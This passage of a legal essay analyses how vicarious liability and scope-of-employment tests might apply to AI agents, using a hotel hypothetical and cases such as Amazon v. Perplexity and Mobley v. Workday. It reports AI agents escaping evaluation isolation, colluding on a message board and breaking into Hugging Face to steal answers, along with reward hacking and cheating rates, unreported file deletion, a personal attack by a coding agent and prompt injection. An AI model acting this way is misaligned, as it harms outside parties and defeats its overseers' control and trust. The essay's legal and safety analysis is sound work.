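English courts apply a two-stage test for vicarious liability, which the UK Supreme Court restated in its 2023 decision about the Jehovah's Witnesses. The court first asks whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer was employment or akin to it. It then asks whether the wrongful conduct was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorized to do that the court can fairly treat it as done in the course of that relationship.

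"Akin to employment" is a flexible phrase, and the hotel's relationship with its boiler software would fit it surprisingly well. Lord Phillips's reasons for employer liability in the Catholic teaching order case included the employer's means to pay, work done on its behalf as part of its business, a risk it created by assigning the work, and some control. The hotel's relationship with the software has all of these features. But both stages of the test assume there is a wrongdoer, so the taskforce's objection has to be answered before either stage can apply.

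The taskforce identified a way around the objection for some victims. Its final statement discusses non-delegable duties, which a party can't escape by giving the work to somebody else. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If AI causes a harm that a party had such a duty to protect against, the party is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI.

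This could produce odd differences between victims. If the boiler software scalds a laundry worker, she can rely on the hotel's duty to its employees, but a guest scalded by the same water may have no such duty to rely on. A non-delegable duty is also traditionally a duty to see that reasonable care is taken, so even in the worker's case a court might still have to decide whether the software's conduct was careless.

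The taskforce doesn't see a need for special legislation. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) says the taskforce's overall message is one of confidence that established principles of English law can deal with harm from AI. The Law Commission has been more open to reform. Its *AI and the Law* warns of "liability gaps", in which nobody is liable for what an AI system does, but adds that a gap matters only if it is unsatisfactory given the purposes of liability. In October 2026 the commission opened a consultation on extending strict liability for defective products to software and AI systems, and its *Product liability* page anticipates a final report in late 2027. Such a reform could compensate some of the same victims without treating software as an employee.

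German law has a different rule. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, someone who uses another person for a task is liable for harm that person unlawfully causes while carrying it out. The victim doesn't have to prove that the helper was at fault. But the employer is not liable if it proves that it selected and supervised the helper with reasonable care, or that the harm would have happened anyway. A careful hotel might therefore owe the guest nothing under this section even if a human engineer had scalded him.

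Applying the section to software by analogy would help the guest mainly by shifting the burden of proof. The hotel would have to show that it had chosen, tested and monitored the software properly, and the guest wouldn't have to find out what went wrong inside the software.

The guest might have a stronger claim in contract. Section 278 makes a party to a contract responsible for the fault of people it uses to perform its obligations, as if the fault were its own, and careful selection is no defense. However, the section refers to persons and to fault, so it raises the same difficulty, and German scholars disagree about whether to extend it to software.

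In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed that when a business uses autonomous technology in a way that is functionally equivalent to employing a human helper, its liability should match the existing vicarious liability for human helpers. Under the proposal, courts would generally judge the technology's performance by what the law expects of a human helper. Once machines outperform people, courts would instead compare the technology with other available technology that the business could be expected to use.

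This is the most complete answer to the missing-wrongdoer argument, because it both changes the rule and provides the standard. Its second standard is sensible for work that people no longer do, but it could become demanding. A hotel whose software is better than any engineer might be liable because a rival's software was even better. The reference to what a business could be expected to use should prevent the worst results.

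The proposal would not have made the law uniform across Europe, because each country would have applied its own rule on liability for human helpers. In Germany, a careful hotel could still have avoided liability under section 831. The EU never enacted the proposal. It later published a draft AI Liability Directive that took a different approach, but then dropped it.

### Who bears the remaining $1,000

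Suppose the boiler software has a 5% chance each year of causing a scalding accident that results in a loss of $100,000. The hotel can reduce that chance to 1% by installing a valve and an alarm, which together cost $2,000 a year.

The precaution would cut the hotel's expected loss from $5,000 a year (5% of $100,000) to $1,000. The hotel would spend $2,000 to prevent $4,000 in expected losses, so a court that weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents would find the hotel negligent for not taking it. An injured guest could also show that the precaution would probably have prevented the accident, since it prevents four out of five.

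Once the hotel has installed the valve and alarm, it has taken reasonable care. Guests still face the 1% risk, and if the hotel isn't vicariously liable, they bear the expected loss of $1,000 a year. *AI and the Law* describes the same situation with a rigorously tested household robot that injures an infant. The injury may be foreseeable, but if the companies involved took all reasonable precautions, they haven't breached any duty and may owe nothing.

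The table assumes that the hotel has taken the precaution. Whether vicarious liability would shift the $1,000 depends on how the remaining accidents happen. In some, the software leaves the water too hot when any competent engineer would have turned it down. In others, a reliable sensor fails without warning and shows 50°C when the water is at 65°C, which would have misled a careful engineer too.

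| Rule | Hotel's expected yearly cost | Guests' expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for the hotel's own negligence | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Vicarious liability, if an engineer would have been at fault in every remaining accident | $3,000 | $0 |
| Vicarious liability, if an engineer would have been at fault in 60% of them | $2,600 | $400 |
| Vicarious liability, if an engineer would have been at fault in none | $2,000 | $1,000 |
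| Strict liability for every accident | $3,000 | $0 |

The hotel would install the valve and alarm under any of these rules, because going without them would cost it $5,000 a year in expected damages. Vicarious liability would also give it a reason to take precautions that a court might never hear about, such as reading the software's error reports every week.

It would also affect whether the hotel uses the software. Suppose the software saves $2,500 a year compared with an older system that never scalds anyone. If the hotel pays only for its own negligence, it gains $500 a year after buying the precaution, and its guests lose $1,000 from the remaining accidents. If the hotel had to pay for those accidents too, it would lose $500 a year by using the software, so it would keep the old system. That would be the better result for the hotel and its guests combined.

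With the same numbers, suppose the hotel replaces a human engineer with software that would cause the same accidents, 60% of them through what would be carelessness in a person. The hotel has to pay for the engineer's carelessness, at an expected $600 a year. If the law doesn't hold the hotel liable when software does the same thing, the hotel saves that $600 by replacing him, although its guests are no safer. This is the best argument for treating the two alike, and it doesn't require regarding software as a person.

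The other $400 comes from accidents in which nobody was at fault. Under vicarious liability, the guests would bear that loss whether a human or software ran the boilers. Slaughter and May gives the general English rule that, unless a contract provides otherwise, the person harmed typically bears the risk of harm that is nobody's fault. Making the hotel pay the $400 would require strict liability, and a guest could then fairly ask why the hotel should not also pay for its engineer's blameless accidents.

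## Scope of employment and AI agents that depart from their task

Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable only for torts its employees commit within the scope of employment. Even if a court assumed that an AI agent can be an employee and can commit a tort, it would still have to decide which of the agent's torts fell within that scope.

### Detours and frolics

The standard examples involve drivers. If the bakery's driver leaves his route for five minutes to buy cigarettes and hits a cyclist on the way, the bakery is usually liable. Lawyers call this a detour, a small departure from the job by an employee who will soon return to it. If he takes the truck to the beach for the afternoon and hits someone there, he is on a frolic and the bakery is not liable. The term comes from *Joel v Morison*, an 1834 English case in which Baron Parke said that a master isn't liable for a servant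 who goes on "a frolic of his own".

An employee can break the employer's rules and still be acting within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus anyway and overturned it. The company was liable because he was doing his job, though badly and against orders, in what he took to be the company's interest. If a ban were a defense, any employer could escape liability by forbidding its employees to commit torts.

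### The purpose test and the characteristic-risk test

Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Agency makes scope of employment a test of purpose. Employees act within the scope when they do assigned work or engage in other conduct under the employer's control. An act falls outside it when it is part of an independent course of conduct "not intended by the employee to serve any purpose ...". The word "any" favors victims, because an employee who acts only partly for the employer is still within the scope.

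Other courts look at the employer's activity instead of the employee's motive. The leading American opinion is Judge Friendly's in *Bushey v. United States* (1968), which concerned a Coast Guard ship under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. A seaman came back drunk from shore leave late at night and turned wheels on the drydock wall. This flooded the tanks on one side, and the ship slid off its blocks. Judge Weinstein's trial opinion, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, records that the drydock sank within the hour and that its owner sought $750,000 from the government.

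The appeals court held the government liable even though the seaman clearly didn't turn the wheels to serve the Coast Guard. Friendly reasoned that an enterprise can't fairly disown accidents characteristic of its activities. The crew had to cross the drydock to reach their ship, and seamen on leave drink, so some damage to the drydock was to be expected, even if nobody could have predicted this particular kind. But the government would not have been liable if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because he posed no greater risk there than any other customer.

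The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999). A charity ran homes for troubled children and, after checking his background, hired a man who turned out to be a child abuser. His duties included bathing the children and putting them to bed. The abuse was the opposite of what the charity wanted, but the court held the charity liable because the job had materially increased the risk of abuse. An employer isn't liable merely because the job put the employee at the place and time of the wrong. Judges are to consider how much opportunity the job gave the employee to commit the wrong, whether the act furthered the employer's aims, whether it arose from friction or intimacy inherent in the work, how much power the employee had over the victim, and how vulnerable the victim was.

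The UK Supreme Court put more weight on motive in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). An internal auditor at Morrisons, a supermarket chain, resented a disciplinary warning. When the company asked him to send payroll data to its outside auditors, he kept a copy and later published the personal details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. Two lower courts held Morrisons liable, partly because it had entrusted him with the data. The Supreme Court reversed. His job had given him the opportunity, but he was pursuing a vendetta against his employer. The court considered it highly material whether he was acting on the company's business or for personal reasons. It distinguished child abuse cases, in which courts look at the authority the employer gave the abuser over the victim.

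Leaking data is arguably a characteristic risk of giving staff access to it, so a court following *Bushey* might well have held the employer liable in *Morrison*. For human employees, the choice of test matters mostly in cases like these, where an employee does something at work for personal reasons.

### An employee with no private life

An AI agent has no personal errands or grudges, so it can't go on a frolic in the ordinary sense. DeMott rejected the frolic comparison for a similar reason when she wrote about malfunctioning programs. The typical problem is that the agent pursues its assigned goal by means nobody would have allowed, which is much closer to what the bus driver did in *Limpus* than to what the auditor did in *Morrison*.

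The purpose test gives strange results if a court applies it literally. Software arguably intends nothing, so it never intends to serve its employer. The hotel would then be more likely to escape liability the further its linen software departed from its instructions, because a large enough departure would count as an independent course of conduct. A court could instead treat the assigned goal as the software's only purpose. The hotel would then be liable for practically any tort the software committed, and the scope of employment rule would do little to limit liability.

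A better version of the test would be whether someone reading a record of the software's actions would recognize the harmful step as a way of doing the assigned work. Courts usually infer a human employee's purpose in the same way. Cases would still be difficult when training has given a model tendencies that are neither its employer's purposes nor its own in any familiar sense, such as a tendency to seek high scores from whatever is grading it.

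The characteristic-risk test avoids the problem because it depends on the employer's activity, not the agent's state of mind. But it requires deciding how broadly to describe that activity. If a hotel's AI agent breaks into a computer, that is hardly a characteristic risk of running a hotel, but it may be a characteristic risk of giving an AI agent a goal, a set of passwords and no supervision.

### Tool use, joint planning and drift

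Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes to replace the question of motive with one about plans. The proposal borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action by the plans people make and who describes acting together as a matter of plans that fit into one another. Yao doesn't claim that AI agents really share plans with their users, only that users treat them as if they did, and that harm tends to occur where the apparent plan breaks down. There are three categories:

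- In **pure tool use**, a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary law on defective products applies.
- In **joint planning**, either the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent recommends something and the person carries it out.
- In **autonomous drift**, the agent replaces the goal with one that the person never endorsed.

One example of joint planning is a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The organizers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, illustrate the version in which a person acts on the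 software's advice. For drift, Yao uses a scenario based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, in which a companion chatbot gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, although none of his requests led to it.

A court would classify the particular harmful step, not the whole incident, by checking the agent's log for the answers to four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
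2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary, for example by being irreversible or affecting outsiders, without anyone confirming it?

The second question mostly decides the category. If the chain exists, an unauthorized step is still joint planning; if it doesn't, the agent has drifted, which Yao calls a "computational frolic". The fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked first, but doesn't decide the category by itself.

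This improves on asking what software intended, because the questions are about records that a court can read. It also handles mixed cases well. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work. Under Yao's analysis, the interaction began as joint planning and moved toward drift when the agent responded to the rejection by attacking the maintainer.

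The legal consequences Yao assigns are less convincing than the way the framework sorts cases. When a user sets only the goal, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, so the user is generally not liable for the means it chose. When the agent drifts from its task, Yao treats the drift as a frolic, which releases the user completely, and the developer faces strict product liability. The user therefore tends to escape liability in both cases, which are the ones Yao works hardest to distinguish. The contractor comparison is also doubtful for the hotel, because it has the right to control how its software does the work.

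It is also unclear who pays in the joint planning cases. The paper names "the developer or deployer", but these may be different companies, and the hotel is both a deployer and a user. The frolic comparison is clearest when a user harms somebody else by delegating to software. In the companion chatbot example the user is the victim, so releasing him from liability does not determine who is liable.

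Another problem is how long the chain between the assigned task and the agent's act may be. Nearly any act can be a means to nearly any goal if the agent is resourceful enough, and a model can write down a subgoal that makes its next step look connected to the task. Whoever keeps the logs may also be the party most harmed by what they show. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective, which is a sensible answer to the concern about who keeps the logs but doesn't limit the length of the chain.

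A California statute, AB 316, could interfere with any frolic defense. As Yao explains, it stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defense. A hotel that argued its software was on a frolic would be making nearly the same argument. It could reply that scope of employment is part of what the claimant has to prove, not a defense, but a judge might not accept that.

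### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents departed from their task in a way that tests all of these ideas. OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the isolation, set up a message board on one of the company's internal services and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the evaluation.

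METR (2026), which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI reported five days later that its agents were responsible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

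The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but thought the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

Respondeat superior is simpler to apply here than for the hotel, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. (Hugging Face would also have other claims that don't require treating the agents as employees.) Under the purpose test, Hugging Face would argue that the agents were doing assigned work. They were trying to solve the tasks OpenAI had given them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to pursuing the goal. A human employee who reasoned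 like that would be in the same position as the driver in *Limpus*.

OpenAI's best reply is that an evaluation differs from ordinary work. OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do, and stolen answers don't show that. A trainee who breaks into an office to steal the answers to his employer's exam is serving himself, even though the employer told him to pass. The comparison is partly fair, but the trainee wants a job or a promotion. The agents had no reason to seek a high score except that OpenAI had set it as their goal, so it is difficult to find any purpose in their conduct that did not come, at least indirectly, from OpenAI.

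Some agents are harder to classify. OpenAI found that they had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This closely resembles a frolic, and it might count as drift under Yao's questions. Yet the group existed to help its members with tasks that OpenAI had assigned, so a court applying the words "any purpose" could still find a connection. Other agents saw what was on the message board and refused to join. Their refusals don't affect scope, but they make it harder to argue that the agents that joined had no alternative.

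The characteristic-risk test gives a clearer answer. A company that tells capable software to break into systems, with fewer safeguards than the version it gives customers, creates a risk that the software will break into the wrong one. As in *Bushey*, it doesn't matter that nobody foresaw the particular route. OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face, like the bar in Friendly's example, was a stranger far from its premises. But the seaman was no more dangerous at the bar than any other drunk, while 700 cooperating agents trained in hacking are much more dangerous to an outside company than the ordinary public is.

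The warning signs also help Hugging Face's case. An internal OpenAI team had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's investigation also found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behavior. The Coast Guard did not teach its seamen to drink, but OpenAI may have instilled the tendency that caused the harm, so it has an unusually weak claim that the harm was foreign to its enterprise.

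OpenAI probably could not rely on *Morrison* to avoid liability either, because the English court was concerned with employees who act for personal reasons, and the agents had no vendetta.

### How often AI agents cheat

The incident happened during a hacking evaluation with safeguards lowered, so by itself it provides little evidence of what a hotel should expect from a purchasing agent. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary ChatGPT product.

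Better evidence on that point appeared in December 2026, when the security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

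| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures have large margins of error. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

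Even the lowest cheating rate in the table would matter to a business that uses agents every day. If the hotel's software did ten tasks a day, it would cheat about 29 times a year at that rate and about 2,290 times at the highest rate. The real figures for linen orders could be far lower, because Gray Swan's scenarios don't involve linen orders and most purchases offer few opportunities to cheat. But a hotel could hardly claim that cheating by software was unheard of.

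Forbidding AI agents to cheat helps only somewhat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions against cheating. The strictest version, which listed prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some versions of the instructions. All five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute also cheated, which the institute defines as leaving the permitted scope or doing something the rules expressly prohibit, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Both sets of tests involved hacking tasks, where cheating is probably most likely.

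Cheating also spreads between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 33% of agents cheated when their team's shared record was empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% cheated. An employer that puts several agents to work on a shared record therefore adds to the risk, which judges look for under *Bazley*.

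This evidence has little bearing on the purpose test, since a frequent act can still be a private one. It matters a good deal under *Bushey*, but the differences between models matter less, because the court found the risk characteristic even though very few seamen sink drydocks. A hotel would therefore not escape liability just because it chose a model with a rate of 0.8%. That choice would help it more against a claim that it was careless in selecting the software.

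### The supplier's stock system

Suppose the hotel's linen software orders 400 towels on a Friday night, and the mill's website says someone will confirm the stock on Monday. The software is allowed to use only suppliers' public websites, but it is also supposed to finish each order as quickly as possible. It finds a mill employee's password in a forwarded email, logs in to the mill's private stock system, and marks 400 towels as sold to the hotel. The mill had promised those towels to another customer, so it loses $2,000 on that sale, and it spends another $6,000 having its system checked. Assume that a purchasing manager who did the same thing would have committed a tort.

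Under section 7.07, the hotel would first rely on its rule, but *Limpus* shows why that should fail. Its better argument is that entering someone else's computer is so unlike buying towels that it was an independent course of conduct. But conduct falls outside the scope of employment only if it also wasn't meant to serve any purpose of the employer, and the log shows no reason for the login except the hotel's order. The mill should therefore win, even though the hotel gained almost nothing because it didn't need the towels before Monday, since the test depends on the conduct's aim and not its benefit.

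Under the characteristic-risk test, the hotel would argue that intrusion is not part of buying linen. The mill would describe the activity more specifically, as buying linen through software that can read old emails, has been told to hurry and works when nobody is watching. The mill's description is better because Friendly considered seamen crossing a drydock at night, not the Coast Guard's work in general. The mill could cite the cheating rates and Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user-reported incidents, 237 of which an automated classifier labeled as unauthorized access. Nobody has verified the reports, so they are better evidence that people were complaining about such behavior than of how common it is.

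The *Bazley* factors are less one-sided. The hotel gave the software the opportunity to act, and the act furthered the hotel's aims, but the mill is a business with its own security staff, and the software had no power over it. A court would probably still find the connection strong enough. Under Yao's questions, the login counts as joint planning because it was a means to the order. The hotel might then not be liable as user, although it might be liable as deployer. This result is awkward because both traditional tests would probably place the conduct within the scope of employment.

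The tests come apart when the facts change:

| What happened | Purpose test | Characteristic-risk test | *Morrison* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software entered the stock system to finish the order | Hotel liable | Hotel probably liable | Hotel probably liable |
| It then spent the night copying the mill's customer list for other companies' agents | Doubtful | Hotel probably liable | Doubtful |
| Hidden text on a web page led it to delete the mill's stock records | Doubtful | Hotel probably liable | Doubtful |
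| A human purchasing manager deleted the records because he disliked the mill's owner | Hotel not liable | Hotel probably not liable | Hotel not liable |

The hidden text is an example of prompt injection, which works because language models sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. If a stranger tricks an employee into doing damage, the employee usually still means to serve his employer, so the employer is liable. An employee who takes a bribe to do the damage does not mean to serve his employer, so the employer is not liable on that basis. This distinction depends on the employee's intent, which makes it hard to apply to software, whose log may record only that it read an instruction and followed it. Under the characteristic-risk test, the court could instead ask whether being fooled by web pages is a known hazard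 of sending software to read them.

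## Choosing the principal among user, deployer and developer

A court must decide who an AI agent's employer is before it can ask whether the agent stayed within the scope of its employment. The employer was easy to identify in the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer. But most businesses buy their AI agents from another company, which keeps some control over the agents afterwards.

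### Who controls what

Suppose the head of housekeeping tells the hotel's linen software to get a better price from the mill this week. The software emails three other hotels a false claim that the mill's sheets failed a fire test. Its log records a prediction that the mill would cut its price after losing some customers. The mill loses $60,000 in orders. Assume that a purchasing manager who did this would have committed a tort, and that the court is willing to apply employer liability to software.

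Four parties influenced what the software did, although nobody told it to lie. The head of housekeeping set the goal. The hotel gave the software an email account and could have told it to write only to suppliers. The vendor wrote standing instructions, which the hotel has never seen, telling the software to "use every source of leverage" in negotiations. The developer trained the model to try another method when one fails, and the developer's rules about what the model must refuse take priority over everyone else's instructions.

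*AI Agents are not ready*, by Cheong and colleagues, calls this layered control and points out that each layer can contain commercial, safety-related or even hostile preferences that differ from the user's. The head of housekeeping is an employee, so the law already treats her instructions as the hotel's. The hotel is probably a principal because it has the right to direct the software, but it may not be the only one.

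### Shadow principals

Christina Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that agency law has no adequate way to deal with the companies that design, build and market AI agents. She calls them all "developers", which covers both the hotel's vendor and the company that trained the model. She considers them shadow principals because they have persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete, influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Three months earlier, Stocker and Lehr (2025) had used the same term in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* for a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers.

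A shadow principal differs from the hidden principal of traditional agency law, who is the real buyer. The software isn't buying towels for the vendor, but the vendor wrote the instruction about leverage. If a court looks only at the hotel, the hotel pays for conduct it could not fully see or direct, while the vendor, which could have prevented the email, pays nothing. Lee concludes that shadow principals undermine the goals of agency law.

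Human employees are subject to outside influences too. A nurse follows habits that her nursing school taught her, but that doesn't make the school her employer. The school, however, can't change how all its graduates work overnight, as a vendor can with a software update. The persistence of the influence is therefore the strongest part of Lee's argument. This point applies well to a vendor that hosts the software and revises its instructions every month, but poorly to a developer that published a model for download and has had no contact with it since.

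Lee would keep agency law and adapt its existing rules. The obvious candidates are the rules on borrowed employees, joint principals and subagents, which judges developed for people with more than one boss. But the most important ruling so far on who acts through an AI agent came from a computer hacking case.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorized to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's web requests that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and a similar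 California law.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction that banned Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). She thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, whether or not its customers had let the assistant into their own accounts (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). The injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

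The appeal depended on how the assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's description, which comes to this:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser, running on the user's own computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
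4. The servers send back instructions about what to do on the page.
5. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) reports that Perplexity compared the assistant to the browser feature that fills in a user's address. Amazon replied that a passive feature doesn't receive instructions from its maker's servers. Stockopedia reported that Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison at the hearing, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then goes in.

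On August 4, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity. The court found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers. It also found that Perplexity did not use the assistant as a tool to gain access, because the user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Under the statute, the assistant could not be the one gaining access, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

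The court also relied on the rule of lenity, which requires judges to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Amazon's reading of the statute could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. This reason does not apply in an ordinary tort case, where the court decides only who pays damages.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity settles little about agency or vicarious liability. The judges declined to address "whether in other contexts, including tort claims, Perplexity can avoid liability" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They were also reviewing a preliminary injunction, so they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

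When Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges, it gave a better example. A user might type only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's servers would then choose Amazon, present the user's saved login details and click through the store. Amazon argued that such a user never chose to visit Amazon, so "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions". That goes too far, since the user decided to buy paper towels and gave the assistant the means to do it. But the example is a good objection to saying that the user entered Amazon's store, because someone who sends a human shopper out for paper towels does not personally enter the shop the shopper picks.

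The appeals court refused Amazon's bid on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continued in the trial court. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The appeal depended on the details of Comet's design, so a serious factual error about that design could reopen the question of access.

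### Where the browser runs

A different design might have changed the result. Cooley reads the opinion as allowing an AI company to be held responsible for access if it had more control over its agent than Perplexity did, or if its servers communicated directly with the website's. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a company called Power Ventures caused messages to be sent on Facebook's own site. Perplexity's assistant was more like a browser extension in another case, which collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, although the assistant did more than collect data.

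ChatGPT Agent operates a browser on a virtual computer instead of the user's own. If the provider runs that computer, the provider's machine contacts the shop, and the main reason for the ruling no longer applies.

This could matter for the hotel in the earlier example, whose linen software used a mill employee's password to enter the mill's private stock system. If the software runs on the hotel's computer, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the hotel entered the system. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may have entered it, even though the password, the instructions and the damage are the same.

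The distinction makes some sense under a statute about entering computers. It would be a poor rule for torts, because the location of a browser is weak evidence of who could have prevented the harm. A vendor could also avoid liability by moving one part of its product onto its customers' machines. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's post, expects judges to look closely at what each provider does and to hold it responsible once it crosses an undefined line. He predicts inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

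If the user is the one who acts, the user may also be the one sued. The court noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service with customers. Amazon soon applied those terms to people using Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin reported that a message told them access by an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Such a user may have trouble defending herself. HaystackID, a company that manages evidence for lawsuits, warns that records of an agent's actions can be split between the user's device and servers that only the provider controls.

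### *Mobley v. Workday*

A judge in the same federal district as Chesney has been more willing to consider holding the software company liable, and not just its customer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that he said screened applicants with software from Workday, and he was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination rather than the employers.

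Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss Mobley's claim that Workday was the employers' agent. By his account, the employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of deciding whom to reject and whom to recommend. Lin contrasted Workday with the makers of spreadsheets and email programs, who do no screening for anyone. Treating software decision-makers differently from human ones, she wrote, "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She rejected Mobley's separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

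In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. She did not decide in that order whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated, and Workday disputes both.

*Mobley* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* can be reconciled. Neither court treated software as a legal agent, and the possible agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company and therefore a legal person. The courts also answered different questions. The court in *Amazon* had to decide who entered a computer, while the court in *Mobley* had to decide who carried out a task that employers had delegated.

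The false email about the fire test could fit either case. If the hotel bought a program and runs it, the email looks like the hotel's own act. If the vendor sells negotiation as a service and the hotel never touches the settings, the vendor looks more like Workday. Stern and Greenwood, who think the provider could be its customer's legal agent, add that the customer might ratify the provider's unauthorized acts. A hotel that accepted the mill's lower price after learning about the email would risk ratifying it.

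Treating the vendor as the hotel's agent could make the mill's claim against the hotel harder to prove. Vicarious liability mostly covers employees, and a software company with hundreds of customers is not the hotel's employee. The mill would then need to show that the vendor itself committed a tort, or that the software committed one while acting as the vendor's employee.

### Borrowed employees

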